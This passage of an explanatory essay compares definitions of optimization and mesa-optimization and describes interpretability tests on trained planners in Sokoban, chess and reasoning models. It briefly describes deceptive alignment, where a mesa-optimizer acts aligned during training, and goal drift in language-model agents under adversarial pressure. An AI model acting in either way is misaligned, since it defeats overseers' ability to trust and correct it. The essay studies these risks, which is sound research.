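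Unlike Flint's test, MEG does not require recovery. Its result also depends on which outcomes the observer chooses to measure. If a policy always does the same thing in the same situation, some goal defined over its own actions will fit it perfectly, as the crash site did for the satellite. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in the definition and concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. The corridor example supports a narrower conclusion. The observer chooses which goals to consider, but once these include "coin" and "right end", where the agent goes after the coin moves does not depend on the observer.

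### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Inferring a reward from behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning, is harder than inferring a target. Ng and Russell studied this problem in 2000. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. Langosco and colleagues describe two sources of ambiguity that Amin and Singh identified in 2016.

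First, different rewards can favour the same behaviour in every possible situation. Doubling a reward has this effect, as does adding a bonus of 1 for each step right in the corridor and a penalty of 1 for each step left. Every route from cell 3 to cell 10 then collects the same extra 7 points, however much it doubles back, so the bonus does not change which route is best. No perturbation can therefore reveal whether a policy was trained with the bonus.

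The second is that the observer may not have tried a situation in which the rewards favour different behaviour. For example, moving the coin away from the right end lets the observer distinguish a reward for getting the coin from a reward for reaching that end.

Only the second ambiguity matters for the robust-convergence view. Rewards that lead to the same behaviour everywhere also lead to the same end states, so an observer can find the revealed target without knowing which reward is correct. The second ambiguity never disappears entirely, because any finite set of tests leaves some candidates that agree on every test. After the permeable-wall test, for example, "go right" and "go right for at most a thousand steps" would both still fit.

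### Language-model agents

An agent built on a language model usually takes its goal from a written instruction, so the same weights can have many goals. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a test for goals must therefore include the instruction. An agent that buys when told to buy and sells when told to sell will look aimless if only its trades are recorded. They also consider it uninformative to score a language model against the text it writes, since that text is its action. A useful test would measure something outside the text, such as an account balance.

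Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested whether agents keep to their instructions over time. They measured departures from the original goal, which they call "goal drift", against the agent's behaviour in a neutral setting. In some tests the environment contained a competing goal, and in others the agent first had to pursue a different goal as a means to the original one, and the researchers checked whether it went back. All the agents drifted more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and when they were under adversarial pressure, though some kept to their goals much better than others. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ in current agents.

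*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a later paper, similarly concludes that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals. It also cites a 2025 simulation by Backlund and Petersson in which language models ran a vending-machine business, and even capable models sometimes failed catastrophically over long runs.

An agent that drifts under pressure may still recover when the pressure stops. Suppose an agent is told to spend a budget on cutting emissions and puts 90% of it there. Messages urging it to raise profits reduce this to 60%, and then the messages stop. If spending on emissions returns to 90%, the original goal is still the target and the messages were a perturbation within its basin. If it stays at 60%, the messages have moved the agent out of the basin. The tests in which an agent had to return to its original goal after pursuing an intermediate one come closest to this design.

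Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents become more prone to pattern-matching as their context grows longer. An agent's earlier actions remain in its context as part of the loop's state, so each departure from the goal could make the next one more likely, even after the pressure has ended.

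## Two definitions of a learned optimizer

A policy that gets back on course after a push is part of an optimizing system in Flint's sense, whatever computation produces its actions. The best-known definition of a learned optimizer depends only on that computation. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents.

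Gradient descent qualifies as an optimizer because it searches through weights for a low loss. If the trained network also searches, it is a mesa-optimizer. "Mesa" comes from the Greek for "below" and is the counterpart of "meta". Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and its loss or reward the base objective. The mesa-objective is the objective that the network's own search uses. No programmer writes it, so it may differ from the base objective. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called this one of the paper's main distinctions.

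Both definitions exclude the bottle cap. Hubinger and colleagues exclude it because it runs no optimization algorithm, although its designer did. The definitions differ on trees. Flint counts trees as optimizing systems, while Hubinger and colleagues use plants as examples of organisms that only carry out heuristics selected by evolution. They contrast plants with humans, whose brains they say run goal-directed optimization.

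### Four cases

A network that identifies faces in a single pass meets neither definition. *The ground of optimization* classes it as an AI system but not an optimizing system, and Hubinger and colleagues say image classifiers generally do not perform optimization themselves.

The other three cases are possible controllers for a room that starts at 15 degrees and should be at 20. Each minute, a controller can raise the temperature by one degree, lower it by one, or do nothing.

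- The thermostat rule heats when the room is below 20 degrees and cools when it is above.
- The blind planner reads the thermometer once. It considers all 59,049 sequences of ten actions, predicts the temperatures each would produce, and chooses the sequence that keeps the room closest to 20 overall. The best plan is to heat for five minutes and then do nothing. The planner carries this out without checking the thermometer again.
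- The replanner repeats the same search every minute and carries out only the first action of each plan.

In one test, someone opens a window briefly after three minutes, and the temperature drops by four degrees. In another, the heater works at half strength, which the planners' model does not account for. The table shows the temperature after ten minutes.

| Controller | No disturbance | Window opened | Weak heater |
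|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat rule | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Blind planner | 20 | 16 | 17.5 |
| Replanner | 20 | 20 | 19.5 |

The replanner stops at 19.5 because its model predicts that another minute of heating would take the room to 20.5, which is no better. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* notes that many feedback controllers work well even when the model of the system is slightly wrong. A plan that is never revised can't correct for such errors.

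If the target is any temperature within half a degree of 20, the two definitions sort the cases as follows:

| Case | Searches internally | Converges robustly with its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Face classifier | No | No |
| Thermostat rule | No | Yes |
| Blind planner | Yes | No |
| Replanner | Yes | Yes |

The last column depends on which system the observer examines. If the blind planner improved a draft plan step by step, the draft might recover after someone overwrote part of it. Then the planning computation would be an optimizing system, but the room would not be part of one.

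### Whether a part can be an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues classify a network on its own, whereas Flint classifies a whole system. He explains why by answering Filan, who had asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer of that person's income, since nobody can earn money without a liver. Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system that needs the liver to work. But he thinks asking whether the liver is the part that optimizes is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. He advises asking whether the overall system is an optimizing system, and not expecting "is X an optimizer?" always to have an answer. Filan replied that a liver clearly optimizes for some things, such as keeping the body stable, but not for income.

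A commenter on Flint's essay proposed that an object solves a task if adding it to an environment creates an optimizing system whose target is the completed task. By this definition, the thermostat rule solves the task of keeping the room at 20 degrees, but the blind planner does not.

The proposal can count a program as solving a task when a person does the work. For example, an accounting program and an accountant together converge on correct accounts, so the program would qualify even if the accountant makes all the corrections. The commenter suggested requiring the system to reach its target even when someone also disturbs the human's behaviour.

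### An argument without search

The same commenter used this idea to restate the argument that training may produce mesa-optimizers. Deep learning needs so many examples that training a separate network for every task, each relearning how the world works, would never reach human performance. If deep learning produces an AI as general as a person, it must therefore be one system that can solve many tasks. Most valuable tasks are too complex and noisy for a fixed series of steps, so they require a system that keeps steering towards the result. The commenter considered it an advantage that this argument assumes neither a search nor a mesa-objective.

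Another reader objected that the general system might be a large predictive model with a hand-written interface that decides how to consult it. The combination could solve many tasks, though neither part alone would be an optimizer. The commenter replied that the argument was about the combination. This reply answers the objection but weakens the argument's conclusion, which no longer implies that gradient descent puts an optimizer inside any one network. The argument also doesn't predict which target the general system will have.

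The commenter conceded that this approach makes intent hard to express, since it deliberately leaves out "motivation", "goals" and "trying". For example, a person who could lock puppies in cages but never would behaves just like someone who can't. Flint suggested defining an AI as aligned if adding it to a system containing a person with a goal makes the system reach the same target faster or more robustly. He agreed that this definition does not capture looking inside an AI to understand its goals.

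### Selection and control

Abram Demski, an AI researcher, argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that the word "optimizer" covers two kinds of process. A selection process can try any option and get feedback on it, and only its final choice counts. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path, and each action changes what it can do next. Hubinger and colleagues' definition includes selection but not control.

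Gradient descent is selection in this sense. Millions of bad weight settings during training do no harm if the last one is good. That would no longer hold if the network served a website's users while it trained, because each bad update would affect someone.

The distinction also affects how to measure optimization. The options in a selection process are explicit, so an observer can compare the result with a random choice. A controller takes only one path, so the observer has to imagine the alternatives. Flint's test partly avoids this problem because an experimenter can disturb the system and run it again.

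Selection and control often occur together. A chess program controls a game by selecting among simulated moves, and the replanner works the same way. A missile may instead use a simple model to track its target and compute its course from a formula. Demski points out that such a missile would have no goal under the search definition, even though it pursues an objective using a model of the world.

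He did not find a precise boundary. The best candidate was whether only the final result matters or every step does. But natural selection seems to be a selection process even though every generation has to survive. He suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two types of system.

### What search adds

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski applied the distinction to trained networks. A mesa-searcher runs an internal optimization algorithm, while a mesa-controller is any trained system that steers effectively towards an objective, with or without search. He argues that the two are equally concerning if they are equally effective, because the consequences are the same.

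He also doubts that anyone can say where search ends and other computation begins. For example, to find √2 to three decimal places, a program could square every number from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.001 and keep the one whose square is closest to 2. It could also halve the interval about ten times, each time keeping the half that contains the root. Newton's method, starting from 1, takes three steps, and a lookup table returns a stored answer. Demski describes a similar range of methods and proposes including all of them.

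The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that "mesa-controller" would then include any highly competent policy. Demski responded by excluding systems that are totally "myopic", such as a question-answering system whose answers don't systematically push the world in any direction. He left open exactly what "myopic" should mean.

Another writer makes nearly the same distinction, using "consequentialist" for any model that robustly steers the world towards some outcome. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is one, because it steers games towards wins even without tree search. The writer agrees that the danger comes mainly from the steering, but argues that search could still matter. A search can find a plan that never occurred in training, including a deceptive one, while a system without search needs another way to discover it. Rules learned in training might also stop working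 altogether in new conditions, while a system that searches might keep competently pursuing the wrong goal. And a search procedure may be simpler than a large collection of rules, so training that favours simple solutions may favour search.

In the room example, two controllers that are equally effective in familiar conditions can behave differently in new ones. Suppose a window stays open and heat escapes as fast as the heater supplies it, leaving the room at 14 degrees. The thermostat rule keeps the heater on, but the room gets no warmer. If the replanner's actions include closing windows and its model predicts the result, it will close the window, even if it never did so in training. A larger set of rules could include "close open windows", but training would have to produce that rule or a more general one. Demski's claim is therefore safest when two systems are equally effective in every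 situation they might meet, which tests in familiar conditions can't show.

### Explicit and fixed objectives

Hubinger and colleagues note that an observer can make up an objective to fit any behaviour, even a bottle cap's. Requiring an explicit objective rules out such trivial cases.

Taken literally, however, the requirement excludes some ordinary optimization programs. One line of code can find 1/√x by repeating

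new y = y × (1.5 − x y²/2)

With x = 2 and a first guess of 0.5, the estimates are 0.625, 0.693 and 0.707. This is Newton's method, but the line never computes how far y is from the answer. Flint's square-root program computes (x² − 2)² on every pass but uses only its slope. Deleting the unused calculation wouldn't change any of the estimates, so it would be odd if the deletion stopped the program from being an optimizer. One commenter suggests allowing objectives that an observer can deduce fairly directly from how a system works, but not ones invented to fit its behaviour.

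Critics of the search definition add that humans may not meet it, since the brain presumably has no part that encodes a single objective for the rest of the brain to maximize. In that case, the definition would exclude the standard example of a mesa-optimizer.

Demski puts more weight on the explicit objective than on the search. A system that stores its goal separately from its knowledge of the world can combine the two in new situations, and its errors may then all push towards the same wrong outcome. If a system has no such goal, one harmful habit is little reason to expect others that serve the same end. Demski still wants to prevent harmful steering in general, but thinks explicit goals may be easier to build a theory around.

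A separate dispute is about whether an optimizer's objective has to stay the same. One side argued that the language model GPT-4 is an optimizer because it will optimize for almost anything a prompt requests, just as gradient descent minimizes whatever loss a programmer supplies. If having no objective of its own disqualified GPT-4, it would disqualify gradient descent too. The other side replied that "gradient descent" can mean either the general method, which needs a network and a loss, or a particular training run, which already has its loss. Hubinger and colleagues can speak of "the base objective" only in the second sense. On this reading, a model that can optimize for many things on request is not a mesa-optimizer, because it has no single mesa-objective.

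Both sides can be right about different systems. A replanner that takes its desired temperature as an input has no fixed target until someone sets that input, and each setting gives it a different target. In Flint's terms, this makes the system highly retargetable. Similarly, a language model's objective may be a property of the model together with its prompt.

### Computation, learning and one-shot solutions

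One reader of Flint's essay preferred to define optimization by the computation a system performs, for example "planning via abstraction towards some goal". The reader argued that robustness depends on how large a disturbance is. Pressing a switch is a tiny physical change, but it can turn off a powerful AI. To explain why this differs from a small push to the object being moved, an observer must already know which part does the optimizing. The reader admitted that the first definition left out evolution and would probably need broadening.

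Flint would answer the switch by reporting robustness separately for each type of disturbance, as he does for the robot and the ball. This avoids ranking disturbances on one scale, but it leaves "more robust" without a clear meaning when one system withstands pushes and another withstands damage to its code.

The critical review beneath the essay, which called the clause about perturbations redundant, proposes defining agency as optimization plus learning. Without learning, the reviewer argues, "optimization risks" would include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions from those for AI risks. Swapping the heating and cooling controls shows what learning adds. The thermostat rule then drives the room ever further from 20 degrees, and so does the replanner, because its model never changes. A controller that used the first minute's drop to 14 degrees to correct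 its model could bring the room to 20 six minutes later.

The reviewer also asked for an example of an AI system that optimizes but is not an agent, since Flint had given only trees as an example. The path-independent maze networks are a candidate, because they reach the same answer from very different internal states but don't act on anything outside themselves.

Learning is no easier to define than search. Researchers trained a network on a series of games in which it had to find which of several options gave the highest reward. With its weights frozen, the network tried different options and then kept choosing the best one. Some readers interpreted this as a learning algorithm emerging inside the network. A sceptic replied that any good policy responds to what it observes, just as a network playing the video game Pong responds to the ball's position.

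Another objection is that Flint's definition requires a process that unfolds over time. To minimize 3x² − 12x, a program can compute the slope, 6x − 12, and set it to zero to get x = 2. It doesn't start with a guess and move gradually closer to the answer. If someone changes the 12 in the slope to 18 before the last step, the program returns 3, and nothing corrects the error.

Flint called this a fascinating case, but asked why depending on time should count against a definition. The objector answered that the problem "find the x that makes f(x) largest" does not involve time, so it would be surprising if solving it had to. The objector also pointed out that a direct solution may contain a loop. For instance, a computer may use iteration to find the square root in the quadratic formula. The loop converges on the square root, but the calculation as a whole does not converge on the solution.

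Another commenter suggested calling a procedure that returns the highest value a "maximizer" and keeping "optimizer" for processes that improve step by step. This fits Flint's emphasis on recovery, and it allows for a network that computes an excellent plan in one pass, without searching through alternatives or converging. Such a network could still become part of an optimizing system if it solved the problem again after every observation.

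### Consequences for mesa-optimization

These criteria change what it means to say that training may produce an optimizer:

| Criterion | Which controllers count | What "its objective" means | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search | Blind planner, replanner | The score used by the search | Rules that steer towards a harmful outcome |
| Robust convergence | Thermostat rule, replanner, each with its room | The outcome the system returns to | Harmful plans that don't recover from disturbance |
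| Convergence and learning | The controller that corrects its model | The outcome it reaches in many different worlds | Competent policies that do not adapt |

Some trained networks already count as optimizers under the robust-convergence definition, because walking robots and maze-solving networks recover from disturbances. It is still unclear how broad their basins of attraction are and what targets they converge to. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the same robots count only if their networks search internally, and their behaviour alone can't establish that.

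The two definitions can assign different objectives to a system that meets both. If the replanner's thermometer reads two degrees too high, its search aims for 20 but the room settles at 18. An observer who watched the room recover from an open window would take 18 as the target. This revealed target predicts where the room will end up, but the replanner acts as it does because of its score. Correcting the thermometer would make the room settle at 20 without changing the score.

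Hubinger and colleagues chose search because they assume it gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective. They say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. Whether it is necessary seems to matter for safety, because a test that looked only for search could miss a policy like the CoinRun agent's. That agent kept going right when the coin was elsewhere, which would be a failure whether or not its network searched.

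The robust-convergence view has the opposite weakness. A planner might write a harmful program that works only if nobody interferes, and one uninterrupted run could do damage. The view is also of little help with a system that behaves well for the wrong reasons. Hubinger and colleagues describe deceptive alignment, in which a capable mesa-optimizer behaves during training as if it shared the base objective. Such an optimizer would return to the same target as an aligned system after every disturbance the testers tried, unless one gave it a reason to act differently.

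More recently, Redwood Research has reasoned about an AI's motivations from how well the resulting behaviour scores in reinforcement learning. It notes that researchers have predicted an AI that pursues reward for its own sake, one with a mix of context-dependent habits, and one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. All three could behave in ways that training strongly rewards, so telling them apart requires observing the AI in new situations or finding evidence inside the network.

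## Tests for optimization inside trained networks

An experimenter can look for convergence inside a frozen network by disturbing its computation partway through a run. The test has five steps:

1. Choose an internal state that might be converging, such as a stored plan or a running estimate.
2. Overwrite it in the middle of a run, then leave the network alone.
3. Check that the next stage of the computation changed.
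4. Check that the run still reached the same result, or another member of the same target set.
5. Make a small edit that should change the target, and check that the new target is as robust as the old one.

Step 3 is an essential control because a result also survives if the network never used the overwritten state. Three small programs show the difference. The first, the averaging program, repeats the rule (z + 1)/2 from the equilibrium example and outputs the result. The second applies the same rule to two separate numbers and outputs only one. The third adds 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and outputs the total.

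All three programs start at 0 and reach 0.875 after three steps. Someone then overwrites the number with 9. In the second program, they overwrite the copy that doesn't affect the output.

| Program | Output one step later, undisturbed | Output one step later, disturbed | Output 20 steps later, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.94 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Idle copy | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Fixed additions | 0.94 | 9.06 | 9.12 |

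The first two programs both ended at 1, but only the averaging program's output recovered from a disturbance. The third program used the overwritten number and never corrected it.

The path-independent maze networks nearly pass the whole test. They reach the same answer from very different internal states, extra steps improve their answers, and moving the exit changes the target. Most other studies of trained networks cover only some parts of the test.

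### Networks trained to be optimizers

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, trained recurrent networks to do the job of gradient descent. Such a network carries an internal state h from one step to the next. At each step it receives the gradient for one parameter x of some problem and computes

new h = F(h, gradient)

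new x = x + w · (new h)

Here F is the trained rule and w is a list of trained output weights. The network applies F to each parameter separately. The researchers trained one network for each of four tasks, ranging from random regression problems to training a digit classifier with 82,250 weights. Each network reached a lower average loss over its runs than three standard methods with carefully tuned settings.

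An experimenter could disturb either the internal state h or x. On three of the four tasks, h converged to the same fixed point on every test problem. Near that point, the networks had learned momentum, a standard technique in which a velocity v carries over from step to step and gradually decays. Suppose v shrinks by 10% per step, and someone adds 0.1 to it where the gradient is zero. The internal state recovers on its own as the velocity decays back to zero, but in the meantime x moves by 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 0.9, and it returns only if the gradient then pushes it back.

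On the digit task, h could settle anywhere along a line of fixed points, and its position on the line affected the learning rate. Pushing h along the line should therefore cause a lasting change in the learning rate.

The evidence that x recovers is less direct, because the analysis follows undisturbed runs. On one task, minimizing a function with a curved valley, the runs started from points spread over a grid, but always with h at its initial value. On two of the other tasks, the learning rate changed as h settled, even without any gradients, so a parameter overwritten late in such a run would be updated at a different learning rate from one that started in the same place. The direct test would be to overwrite x late in a run and let the network continue.

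One mechanism the networks learned was to limit their response to large gradients, a soft version of gradient clipping. This should broaden the basin of attraction. In the square-root program with a step size of 0.001, for example, overwriting the estimate with 30 makes it diverge. If no correction could exceed 1, the estimate would instead move to 29, 28 and so on, and eventually reach √2.

These systems are easy to retarget because a different loss supplies different gradients to the same frozen network. How well the network performs depends on how much the new problem resembles the ones it was trained on. The network never receives the loss itself, so it does not clearly meet Hubinger and colleagues' requirement of an explicit objective.

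### Regression inside a transformer

A transformer might also carry out gradient descent within a single forward pass. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 argument by von Oswald and co-authors that transformers perform linear regression on the examples in their prompts, and so are mesa-optimizers for the regression loss.

A small example shows how attention could do this. Suppose the prompt gives the input–output pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the output at 3. The model to fit is output = w × input, starting from w = 0. With a learning rate of 0.1 and half the total squared error as the loss, the first step gives

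w = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1

so the prediction at 3 is 3. Attention without the softmax function multiplies each example's output by the product of its input and the query, then adds the results. Here that gives 2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3) = 30, and scaling by 0.1 gives the same prediction of 3.

The layer can also subtract w's prediction from each example's target value, leaving errors of 1 and 2. The next layer repeats the calculation on those errors and adds the result to the prediction. Over successive layers, the prediction goes from 3 to 4.5 to 5.25, approaching the correct value of 6.

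Whether this computation recovers depends on what someone overwrites after the first layer:

| Overwritten after the first layer | Where the prediction heads |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| The prediction, from 3 to 9 | 12 |
| The first example's error, from 1 to 5 | 8.4 |
| The prediction to 12 and the errors to −2 and −4, as if w were 4 | 6 |

Only the last change amounts to moving w, the quantity that gradient descent corrects. The prediction never feeds back into the errors, so nothing corrects it when someone changes it alone. Changing one error alone in effect changes the data. An experimenter who tried only the second or third change could wrongly conclude that no optimization was happening. In this example each layer also halves the remaining error, so a disturbance near the last layer would mostly remain.

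Critics object that a transformer of this kind implements the gradient step for one loss, not gradient descent in general. To minimize absolute error, for example, a layer would need the sign of each error, whereas this one uses its size. They would reserve "optimizer" for a process that can take on a new objective, since otherwise an observer could apply the word to any program.

By that standard, Flint's square-root program isn't an optimizer either, because its code contains the slope of one expression. But changing the pairs in the prompt changes the best value of w, much as changing a 2 to a 3 retargets Flint's program. A transformer that could switch between several losses would be a stronger case, but it is unclear how much of a circuit could change before it counted as a different circuit.

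The regression result also provides little evidence by itself about language models trained on ordinary text. It assumes a fixed loss, whereas a language model may have to infer the task from its prompt. One simple check is to shuffle the examples. A gradient step on the total error is the same for any order of examples, so if shuffling them changes a model's answer, the model must be doing something other than taking such a step, or something in addition to it.

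### Editing a plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares on a grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The best-studied network for this game, DRC(3,3), runs three recurrent layers three times before each move and keeps its internal state between moves. It learned to play through reinforcement learning, without being given a model of the game.

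In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a plan from the network's internal state. For each square, one probe predicts the direction in which the agent will next enter it, and another predicts the direction in which a box will next leave it. To change the plan, the researchers added the probes' vectors to the state.

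They did this in levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size. The table gives success rates in percent, over 200 levels of each kind.

| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
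| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random edits serve as a control, because a large enough change to any state might push the agent off its usual route. Their success rates varied widely between sets of vectors but on average were well below those of the trained probes. The network therefore uses the plan. The experiment does not test recovery, because the researchers repeated, at every step, the part of the edit that blocked the short route.

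In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) edited plans on difficult standard levels and also stopped editing partway through. While an edit to a box's direction was in place, the agent's action followed it in 49.3% of cases. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without causing an obvious deadlock. The agent tended not to follow edits that would have trapped a box.

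When the researchers stopped enforcing a bad plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. In one nearly empty level, they dictated the box's path for four steps, and the network followed it. When they stopped on the fifth step, the network took a shorter path to the target.

This is the Sokoban experiment closest to the full test. The edit changed the agent's behaviour, so the network was using the edited state, and it then returned to a good plan. But the researchers edited only the square the box or agent was on, and they point out that the rest of the plan still contradicted the edit. The network may have recovered by relying on the unedited parts. A harder test would overwrite the plan on every square once and then let the network run.

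The network also needs time to recover from a disturbance. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, and that its plan improves faster during these detours than at other times. When they made the network wait for six steps at the start of a level, about three-quarters of the early detours disappeared. If a disturbance leads the agent to make an irreversible push before its plan has recovered, the level may become unsolvable.

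### What the Sokoban plan converges on

Researchers can also test recovery by changing the level instead of editing the network. Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route after the first move, and in all five examples the network formed a new route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three of five examples. They suggest that the network may treat some plans as finished. Five chosen examples can't establish a rate, but the results suggest that the plan converges on a route that works, not necessarily the shortest one.

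The mechanism that Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe fits this pattern. They found that individual channels of the internal state store the plan directly. A high value at a square in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box there will move right. The network builds a plan in stages:

1. It marks a few squares next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these marks square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
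3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. If two directions compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

The network usually chooses a shorter path because its two ends meet sooner, and the values along the path do not encode its length. A short route that opens after a longer one has connected would therefore have no automatic advantage. There is also reason to expect the network to recover a disrupted plan, because the boxes, targets and walls remain visible and it can keep rebuilding the plan from them.

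To check that the network uses these channels, the researchers repeatedly cleared what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Clearing the 59 channels that store paths cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and clearing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Clearing a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference between the two groups.

In another experiment, the researchers multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4. The network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 levels, then solved a 40-by-40 level. The edit stabilized longer plans, which broadened the basin without changing the target. Testing retargeting would require changing where boxes should go, perhaps by editing the channels that mark target squares, and then repeating the disturbances.

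Researchers disagree about whether the network searches. Bush and colleagues see a strong resemblance to a search that runs from both ends at once. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, score them and pick the best. They could not find a score for each plan inside the network. The 2025 paper treats the strength of a path as something like a score, and concludes that the network is a mesa-optimizer that acts on an environment. That conclusion, unlike the evidence of recovery, depends on whether path strength counts as an explicit objective.

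### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search, but the network can also choose a move in one pass without the search. The network is a transformer that treats each square as a language model treats a word. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for signs that the network takes future moves into account during this pass.

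In positions where the network finds a single best line, a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Altering the network's activity on individual squares during a forward pass had unusually large effects on the chosen move when those were the squares of future moves. Some attention heads carried information between those squares and the squares of earlier moves.

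Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How much it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

These experiments pass step 3 of the displacement test, but their success counts against step 4. A large effect on the output shows that the network uses the altered information, but also that later layers did not fully correct the change. They might still have corrected part of it, as in self-repair in language models. An experimenter could test this by making the same change at successively earlier layers and seeing whether the effect on the output shrinks.

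*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' analyses and argues that habits learned in training can override look-ahead when this network chooses a move. Someone who finds a search inside a network therefore still has to check whether the search determines the output.

### Errors inserted into written reasoning

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The model takes this text as input as it continues, so the text is part of the model's state. An experimenter can edit it without knowing anything about the network's internals.

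Suppose a model is asked how many pens a shop has left after buying 12 boxes of 8 pens and giving away 6. The model writes that 12 × 8 = 96, and someone changes the 96 to 86 before the model continues. If the final answer is 80, the model used the altered number and did not recover. If it writes that 12 × 8 is really 96 and answers 90, it recovered. If it answers 90 without mentioning the error, it may have corrected the number silently, or it may never have relied on the written step.

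The control from the three small programs helps with this last case. The experimenter can ask for an answer immediately after the altered step and compare it with the answer after further reasoning. An immediate answer of 80 followed by a later answer of 90 would show that the model used the error and then recovered. A second control would reword a correct step without changing its meaning. If the model "corrects" the reworded step as often as a real mistake, its corrections are a habit of style rather than a response to errors.

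In 2023, Lanham and co-authors investigated whether language models rely on their written reasoning, the question in step 3. Recovery is a separate question, and a model that ignored its written reasoning would look perfectly robust.

Bush and colleagues mention self-correction in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, whose developers called such episodes "aha moments". These episodes show that a model sometimes corrects its own text. But examples of successful correction don't show how many errors went uncorrected, or how large an error has to be before the model fails to recover. An experimenter could measure both by inserting errors, knowing where each one is and varying its size and timing.

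### Finding the space where the steps happen

All these tests require the experimenter to guess which internal state to displace. The guess is easier in Sokoban because the network's state has the same layout as the board. In general, though, a network might improve an estimate in small steps while its visible activity seems to jump around.

For example, suppose the square-root program stores each estimate without its decimal point and with its digits in reverse order. It reverses the digits, takes one step of gradient descent, and reverses them again.

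| Pass | Estimate | Stored digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2000 | 00021 |
| 2 | 1.3344 | 44331 |
| 3 | 1.3929 | 92931 |
| 4 | 1.4096 | 69041 |
| 5 | 1.4133 | 33141 |
| 6 | 1.4140 | 04141 |

The estimates approach √2 in ever smaller steps, but the stored numbers show no such pattern. The size of a change to a stored number also doesn't match the size of its effect on the estimate. Changing the last stored digit from 1 to 2 moves the estimate from 1.4140 to 2.4140, while changing the first digit from 0 to 1 moves it by only 0.0001.

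One proposal is to train a second network to translate the visible states into a hidden space and back. The training would favour translations in which successive steps have similar sizes, on the assumption that a local search doesn't make wild jumps. Its proposer offered it only as an illustration, and it might fail. In the example, the true steps shrink from 0.1344 to 0.0007, so a preference for even steps would work against the right translation. A counter that adds 1 each time would satisfy that preference even though it doesn't converge. A flexible enough translation could also make almost any sequence look like a search.

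An experimenter could check a proposed translation by disturbing the network. They would use the translation to choose a displacement in the hidden space, convert the result back into activity, and predict the path the network will then follow. For example, the correct translation of the square-root program predicts that an estimate moved to 0.5 will next become 0.675. A translation that merely fits the recorded runs might not predict this value correctly.

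The Sokoban research shows how much it can matter which part of the state an experimenter edits. The 2024 probes could predict the agent's future moves, but editing the state through them changed the agent's action as intended in only 20.7% of cases, even by the more lenient measure. When Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues edited the channels that store those moves, the rate was 53.2%. They explain that the probes had also picked up channels that correlated with the plan but did not control it. An experimenter who displaced only those correlated channels would have seen no change in the agent's behavior and could have mistaken that for recovery.
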